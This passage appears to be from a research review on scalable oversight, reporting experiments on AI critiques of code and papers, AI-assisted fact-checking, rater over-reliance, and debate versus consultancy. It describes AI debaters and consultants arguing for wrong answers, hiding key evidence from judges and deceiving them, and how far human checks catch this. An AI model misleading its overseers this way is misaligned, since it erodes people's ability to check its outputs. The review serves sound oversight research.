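How well people filter out a critic's mistakes therefore matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from AI assessments, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, so they could tell the two apart somewhat but missed more than half of the errors. Disagreeing with an assessment also had little effect on what they did next. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

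### When the critic misses the error

A critique can also draw attention away from flaws it leaves out. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review small programs with planted problems. The developers wrote 24 reviews without help, 24 starting from a GPT-4 review, and 24 starting from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

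| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported in total (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time spent (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers added very few of the rest. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 without help. Two other developers judged GPT-4's additional issues less severe than the planted ones. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

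The developers had almost the same odds of finding a planted problem with and without GPT-4's review, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes GPT-4's reviews as counterproductive, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Most of the planted problems, such as duplicated code, made the code harder to maintain, and only a minority made the program do the wrong thing.

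The complete list shows that developers will accept correct criticisms when they get them, so the limiting factor in this experiment was how many of the errors the critic found. Critics have become much better since GPT-4, so help like the complete list should now be more realistic. But the list contained no false criticisms, so it couldn't show whether the developers would have rejected any.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the developer has finished their own. This would keep the developer's search independent but save no time. Developers may not like this order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that presented an AI review at the start with one that answered questions on demand, at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers mostly preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew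 the code and how serious the change was. The study measured their preferences, not the bugs they caught. In May 2026, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* still called for experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Errors that the critic missed also affected McAleese and colleagues' one direct test of people's verdicts. Contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and couldn't run the code. Showing them an AI critique of each solution helped only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

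The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They had to generate many solutions to find suitable pairs, but the critic had only one attempt at each and often missed the bug. They also used an early version of the critic without the search procedure, so a stronger critic might do better on the same test.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also reported mixed results. The study gave 32 university graduates in China multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English that most of them found too hard. At one stage, participants saw two AI answers to each question before choosing their own. At the next, they also saw two AI critiques of those answers. Scores at the two stages differed by only a few questions out of 64.

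| Human accuracy | With two AI answers | With AI critiques added |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, larger model | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Having the AI also criticize its own critiques reduced accuracy in three of the four cases and raised it in the other. The critiques' own contribution is best measured against people who saw only the answers, and by that comparison the average gain was about two points. Wen, Lou and colleagues are more optimistic because people were more accurate at most stages than the AI material they were reading, which is encouraging for human oversight in general.

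### Are today's critiques good enough?

AI critics of research papers seem to have improved a great deal. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) collected 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to give authors detailed comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with its own instructions and web search.

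Another model, GPT-5.5, judged which review of each paper was better on each criterion that applied to it. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion. Former editors of major journals, who judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which review was which, also preferred the AI reviews. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews did. AI judges sometimes favour AI-written text, so King and Worthington also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style.

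Other comparisons are less one-sided. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual points from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. The top-rated human reviewers' points were correct 92.3% of the time, and the three AI reviewers' points were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. But the AI reviewers' points were more significant, and they matched or beat those of the lowest-rated human reviewers on every measure. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which added an AI review to the human ones for each paper. People who commented on the trial valued the AI reviews' thoroughness but complained of trivial objections and factual mistakes.

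A preference for one review does not show that the review made anyone's verdict more accurate. The Harvard service told its reviewers to concentrate on helping the author revise, not on whether the paper deserved publication. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers, and nobody used the reviews to reach a verdict that could be checked against a known answer. An editor may reasonably prefer the more complete and better explained review even if both reviews would lead to the same decision or both miss the paper's most serious error.

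A very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that sharing a critique might bring raters' verdicts closer together. Four people rated a paper on the basis of the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, working independently, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and no known correct rating, the trial can't show which group was more accurate. But if raters agree because they have all read the same critique, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

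## Does assistance make the rater's verdict more accurate?

AI assistance can make human raters' verdicts more accurate, but it does so less reliably than it helps them find more flaws. The gain in accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right and how well raters resist it when it is wrong. In the most detailed experiment, by Jain and colleagues, raters became more accurate when the assistant showed them quotations from the web, but not when it added its own reasoning and verdict. Once raters had more practice, even the quotations stopped helping.

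Most of the experiments below gave raters a fact-check or an argued answer instead of a list of flaws. Such help can mislead raters by supporting a false claim or disputing a true one.

### Gains when the assistant is right, losses when it is wrong

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without help. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake: the rater gives a wrong verdict even though the assistant has the right one. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *G* the rater's gain in accuracy when the assistant is right, and *L* the rater's loss when it is wrong, then

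net effect = *aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*

Suppose that raters working alone are right 70% of the time, whether or not the assistant is right. With help, they are right 85% of the time when the assistant is right and 45% when it is wrong, so the gain *G* is 15 points and the loss *L* is 25. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, help raises the raters' overall accuracy by 12 − 5 = 7 points. If it is right only 60% of the time, the change is 9 − 10 = −1 point. The gains and losses cancel when the assistant's accuracy *a* equals *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is 62.5% here.

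Assistance can improve raters' accuracy overall while making them much less accurate where the assistant errs. In the first case, the share of the assistant's errors on which raters are wrong rises from 30% to 55%.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured gains and losses in raters' accuracy in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They had 80 crowdworkers judge claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Each crowdworker judged 20 claims, half of them false, in one of five conditions. The verdict in ChatGPT's explanation was correct for 78% of the claims.

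| What human raters saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%, and passages raised it to 73%. People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong.

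Showing raters ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, instead of a single explanation, reduced over-reliance. It raised their accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when that explanation was right, so the two-sided version is better only if the assistant is right less than 60% of the time. These figures are rough, with 16 people in each condition, but they show why the best form of help depends on the assistant's accuracy.

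### Ten ways to present a fact-check

Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

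The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and human raters working alone were right on 75.1%. A majority vote among several raters increased human accuracy to 80.6%, still below the AI's. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people and keeping the AI's verdict on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new material.

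They then tested whether help would improve people's verdicts on the 280 hard sentences, even though the assistant was less accurate than people on those sentences. They used ten separate groups of about 72 raters. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's fact-check, with warnings that it could be misleading.

| Help shown to human raters | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
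|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations ("evidence") | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| One-turn debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence from the AI helped raters when the AI was right and did not reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. The small rise in accuracy when the AI was wrong, from 61.5% to 64.0%, could be chance. One likely reason the evidence did no harm is that the AI can find a useful quotation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues classified the help as right or wrong by the AI's final verdict alone, so some of the "wrong" help may have contained sound evidence.

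Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. The 45% in the table follows from the group's other figures. The AI was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences, where raters gained 14.7 points, and wrong on 39.5%, where they lost 16.5, for a net gain of about 2.4 points. If the AI had been right 87.7% of the time, as it was on the full set, the same gains and losses would give a net gain of about 11 points. A test on all the sentences could therefore favour help that misleads raters on the cases where their judgement is most needed. Adding the AI's stated confidence to the full fact-check didn't stop it from misleading them.

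The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations are the best form of help. The group that saw the full fact-check without a confidence score did worse when the AI was wrong, and the probability of so large a difference by chance was below 0.1%. For the overall gain from quotations, that probability was 2.3%, and this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. The overall lead of quotations over the full fact-check was not statistically significant.

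The researchers also offered raters double pay for getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much even with the bonus.

In the debate condition, raters saw two full fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They showed no over-reliance, but they gained nothing when the AI was right. They may have ignored the help. This was a weak version of debate because neither side answered the other, the model had not been trained to argue for both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition. Other debates have helped human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after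 it.

### When explanations do less harm

Explanations seem to be less dangerous when people can easily check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it in 62.5% of the cases where it was right and answered correctly in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. With an explanation written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy reached 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text, whereas a fact-checker has to look for evidence elsewhere.

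The way an interface presents evidence also matters. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could open two source documents on the same page, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, people followed the links only 10–28% of the time. People in the 2026 study accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they also saw an explanation and 35.5% when they did not, but the difference was not significant.

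But explanations made people check less. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who saw one. The participants' choice was also easier than a rater's, because they could ask for more research if they had doubts, whereas a rater normally has to decide whether the answer is good.

### Practised raters stop benefiting

Jain and colleagues later repeated their fact-checking experiment with the same pool of raters, many of whom now had more experience. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard ones, their accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The most leading form of help, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

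After the first test of the different forms of help, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. Using these people's majority verdicts on the hard sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest gave the study's best accuracy, 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people in the earlier test were unaided. But former participants could take part again, so some of that two-point gain probably came from practice. In the later wave, when the researchers tested both groups at the same time, the combination was 90.3% accurate with unaided raters and 90.5% accurate with raters who saw the evidence.

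Combining people with the AI therefore remained useful, but showing them evidence added almost nothing. This matters for companies that employ experienced raters, since a benefit found in a test on newcomers may disappear as they gain experience, partly because they learn to find for themselves what the assistant used to show them.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Checking an answer online may not remove the influence of having read it first. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues ran two experiments with human raters who knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time.

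In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then talked to an early ChatGPT model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They reached 73%, against 69% for the others, but the improvement after the conversation didn't differ significantly between the groups. The two-sided arguments did raise accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned to test for this.

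Participants found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they did so by drawing out contradictions, combining information from different replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that gives consistent but wrong answers.

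The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up to help them check its answer.

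Overall, participants were about as accurate with the list of suggestions (73%) as without it (74%). Specialists judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave, participants with the list did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each right answer.

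In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and believe information that supports what they already think. A person may confirm several true details in an answer and then trust its conclusion, even though the conclusion depends on something else. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related error, in which people treat an AI's advice as independent of their own information even though both rest on the same evidence. A rater who finds a web page that supports the AI's answer may count it as a second opinion, although the AI may have learned from that page.

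The experiment does not prove that reading GPT-4's answer caused the misplaced confidence, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be those on which a web search tends to mislead people. To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed a large group who did the same research without seeing the answer. They had only ten, who averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of people who saw the answers were much less spread out, as you would expect if many of them largely followed GPT-4.

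### Why deferring to the AI is hard to beat

A rater who always accepts the AI's answer is as accurate as the AI. To do better on questions with two possible answers, the rater has to overturn wrong answers much more often than right ones. If the rater overturns a share *v* of the AI's wrong answers and a share *u* of its right ones, then

accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*v*

The rater's verdict is more accurate than the AI's answer only if *v*/*u* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability that the AI is right, *v* is the probability that the rater overturns a wrong answer, and *u* is the probability that the rater overturns a right one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the rater must be more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio must exceed nine if the AI is right 90% of the time, and nineteen if it is right 95% of the time.

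In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants overturned 37.5% of the wrong answers and, by implication, about 18% of the right ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, since they were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so they had to be more than three times as likely to do better than accepting every answer. A rater who overturned 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would reach 82.5% accuracy with that AI. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same rater would reach 87% and do better by accepting every answer.

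A rater who always defers to the AI, however, provides no oversight. If the rater is judging the AI's own answer, deferring means approving everything, so the false positive rate is 100% and the verdicts provide no training signal. A rater who is less accurate than the AI overall may still catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Comparing the rater's verdicts with deference shows whether the rater's disagreement is worth acting on, which overall accuracy alone can't show.

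A person working with an AI can score higher than either would alone, even without evaluating the AI's answers carefully. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an assistant did outscore both the model alone and people alone. On the specialist exam questions, participants were less often right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. For example, someone who knows 40% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time will score 85%. This advantage shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions that people can answer themselves.

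The explanation fits the exam questions better than the reading questions, where people may have contributed other skills. The published version of *Confirmation bias* (2026) also limits its negative results to the simple methods tested.

Earlier research on people working with AI found the same difficulty across many tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an assisted rater does.

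The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one study, the AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. People working with CriticGPT also added little to its coverage of severe bugs.

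The pattern has persisted with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies measured the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so errors in individual results are likely.

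### Assisted raters correct fewer of the AI's errors

The largest test on safety-related judgements found large losses in accuracy that barely showed in the averages. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 human raters on 3,957 items, including factual claims, possible deception by AI systems and plans for AI agents. Some raters worked alone. Others chose among up to three AI-written answers with reasons, or reviewed a task that an AI had split into parts and largely filled in. The researchers combined three raters' verdicts on each item.

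| Accuracy of human majority | No help | Several AI answers | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

On items the AI got right, people's accuracy rose 7.3 points when they saw several answers and 11.5 points with the split tasks. Overall accuracy barely changed, because it fell on items the AI got wrong. With several answers, the AI was right on 65.3% of items, and people's accuracy fell 16.1 points on the other 34.7%. The net effect was a fall of 0.8 points (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1). The comparisons were observational, so differences other than the help may account for part of the change.

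Offering raters a list of alternatives did not make them choose independently of the AI. On two of the datasets, when the AI preferred a wrong answer but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time. They did not know which answer the AI preferred, and the answers appeared in random order, so they were not simply following a recommendation. The wrong answers may have been more convincing.

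Unaided people were right on 12.7% of the items where the AI was wrong, so always choosing the correct verdict when the two differed would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. But the researchers could not find a reliable way to choose. Even the best routing rule for each combination of task and method was, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source. The routing that Jain and colleagues used for fact-checking therefore may not transfer easily to other tasks.

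When a rater's job is to stop unsafe behaviour, a change in which errors they make can matter more than a change in their average accuracy. On unsafe detailed plans for an AI agent, unaided people gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% when they had several AI answers to choose from and 84.9% with the split tasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance.

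## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

Debate has helped human judges answer questions about a story they could not read. Their accuracy reached 84% in one experiment and 88% in another, compared with 60% or less without help. Debate did not help in two earlier experiments, in which judges could skim the story. All four experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading questions also used in the tests of persuasive wrong answers. Part of the benefit seems to come from debaters finding the right passages for the judge, regardless of what they then argue about them.

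### Arguments that added nothing to quotations

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters plus one to three quotations. Neither saw the other's argument. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

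The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story on the screen. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the text. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations added. Adding arguments to the quotations did not help, and judges got 71.7% right. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

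The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither side replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore had writers rebut the existing arguments, again with quotations. The judges, this time the better-performing half of a group of 32 freelancers, had five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. Otherwise they answered wrongly or abstained. The difference stayed small when the researchers changed the scoring to reward judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

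A genuine quotation can be used to support a wrong answer, as one question from the second experiment shows. In the story, an alien ship has carried off a group of people, and the judge must decide what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's talking machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge would have to read all of it to be sure.

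### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. The judge saw only the arguments and some short, genuine quotations, but could ask questions and decide when to stop. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone with unlimited time got right.

Twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student took turns as debaters and judges. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judge was always a person. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges received as much material per round in consultancy as in debate.

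Human judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. No group judged without help, but in 91% of debates the judges' starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so without help they would have done little better than chance. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a mistaken official answer.

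The ten-point advantage over consultancy is weak evidence by itself. A difference that large would occur by chance 4% of the time if the sessions were independent, but the same 19 people took part repeatedly. The researchers also added consultancy months after they began collecting debates. They ran partial checks for these problems. Debates were clearly more efficient, though. They lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%.

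Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and in consultancy. Michael and colleagues examined all the wrong verdicts, about two dozen for each procedure, and often found several causes for one error. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching answers. More careful judges and better debaters could avoid many of these errors. In consultancy, the most common problem (52%) was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. More skilled consultants would make this problem worse, because they would be better at hiding evidence.

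Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%), because they could tell which answer was wrong when they caught it in a clumsy lie but were left in doubt when it was honest and unconvincing. GPT-4 also debated poorly, quoting about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters and often repeating quotations. With GPT-4 arguing, human judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, so debate had no advantage.

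Judges' confidence was a weakness throughout. The researchers' logarithmic scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily and deducted points for extra rounds. A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but −1.16 to −1.24 in the other three conditions, even though they chose the right answer at least 74% of the time.

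### AI debaters with human and model judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from AI debaters. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time. Each side wrote about 100 words per round, with a limit of 150. A consultant could write 300 per round, so every transcript stayed within 900 words.

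The debaters could put any words in quotation marks, but software labelled a quotation verified only if it exactly matched text in the story. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. They consider the check essential because without it a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

The researchers recruited 30 people for the human trial and kept 21 as judges. They chose those who agreed well with one another and explained their verdicts well, so the selection did not depend on the right answers. Each judge answered 47 questions over four weeks without feedback. In "static" sessions, judges read a finished transcript, and in "interactive" sessions, they could comment or ask questions after each round.

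| Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50%, not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50%, not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | A model, GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both static (*p* = 0.001) and interactive (*p* = 0.048) sessions. Their 88% is close to the 89% that people scored on hard QuALITY questions when they could read the story without a time limit, although Khan and colleagues expect that readers would score higher on the clearer questions selected for their study. The model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, fell further short of the 92.5% it scored when given the story.

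People also knew when to trust their verdicts. When the researchers kept only the static debates in which the human judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Human judges of debates tended to be underconfident, whereas the model judge was overconfident. Model judges also had faults that would distort a comparison: they favoured longer arguments, sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes accepted unverified quotations. The researchers reduced the first two problems by limiting the length of arguments and running every judgement in both orders.

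Human judges usually chose the wrong answer after a debate because the debater defending the right one had argued weakly, generally by choosing poor quotations. After a consultancy, they usually did so because they had not gotten the key quotations out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues had found both problems with human debaters.

### What changed between failure and success

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates helped and the earlier ones did not. Debates without a fixed end keep debaters under pressure to be truthful, because the opponent may always get another turn to expose a lie. Judges could ask about whatever puzzled them. With the story hidden, judges also had to rely on the debaters, whereas people in the earlier experiments could already get about two-thirds of the answers right by skimming, which left less room for the arguments to help.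 The debaters also differed in skill, and Michael and colleagues changed all of these things at once.

Later experiments varied several of them separately, though mostly with models as judges.

| Change | Who judged | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding counter-arguments, story available | People | None detected |
| More rounds, story hidden | Models | None for strong judges, worse for weak ones |
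| Letting the judge comment and ask questions | People | None |
| Letting the judge comment and ask questions | Models | Slightly worse |
| Removing the quotations | A model | Worse |
| Removing the arguments and keeping the quotations | A model | Better |
| More persuasive debaters | Models | Better |

Extra turns and questions from the judge therefore look less important than they first seemed. In Khan and colleagues' tests with up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. But none of these studies varied the number of rounds for human judges who couldn't see the story. A third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates came from stopping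 too early, so people may need a second round even if models do not.

Parrish and colleagues' writers had also selected genuine quotations directly from the text, and judges who saw only the quotations did at least as well as judges who also read the arguments. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4-Turbo judged without seeing the story. It did best when debaters could only quote, worse when they could both quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. Using their own words gave debaters on the wrong side more room to mislead. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because debates that include them are easier for people to read and closer to how people use AI.

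The best explanation for the change is that hiding the story let debaters help by finding the few lines that matter in a text of 6,000 tokens or more. This remains an inference, because no experiment with human judges hid the story while keeping everything else the same. Kenton and colleagues provide some support. When their model judges could not see the source article, they did better with a debate than without help, but no better than judges who had the article itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also conclude that some of the QuALITY gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. When no evidence is hidden, debaters cannot help in this way, and the results are much more mixed.

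Finding evidence is still valuable. A rater with three minutes to read a long document is in nearly the same position as a judge who cannot see it, and two opponents have reason to show the rater different parts. But the method needs a source that software can check quotations against. Khan and colleagues note that a debate about a scientific question might draw on a large literature, and that a model may also have knowledge it cannot support with a quotation.

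### Why tuning for persuasion raised accuracy

Khan and colleagues used two methods to make their debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In best-of-*N*, a model writes *N* versions of an argument, and a second model that has not seen the story picks the one most likely to convince the judge. In critique-and-refinement, another model writes several criticisms of a draft, the second model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. Neither method uses the right answers. Best-of-*N* worked better, though using more than 16 versions helped little.

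The researchers applied these methods to four language models in various combinations, which gave them 20 debaters of different strengths. The debaters met in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each pair argued both sides of every question, so no debater gained from being given easier answers to defend. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated *E*₁ should beat a player rated *E*₂ with probability

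1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

They also rated each debater separately for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they were defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the debaters with higher overall ratings. When two copies of the same debater meet, the judge's accuracy depends only on the advantage *A*, the rating for right answers minus the rating for wrong ones:

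accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*A*/400))

When the debater arguing for the right answer has no advantage over its opponent, the judge is right half the time. An advantage of 100 Elo points raises accuracy to 64%, and 200 points raises it to 76%, which is about what the model judge achieved with the strongest debaters. Tuning the debaters therefore raises accuracy if it strengthens the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one.

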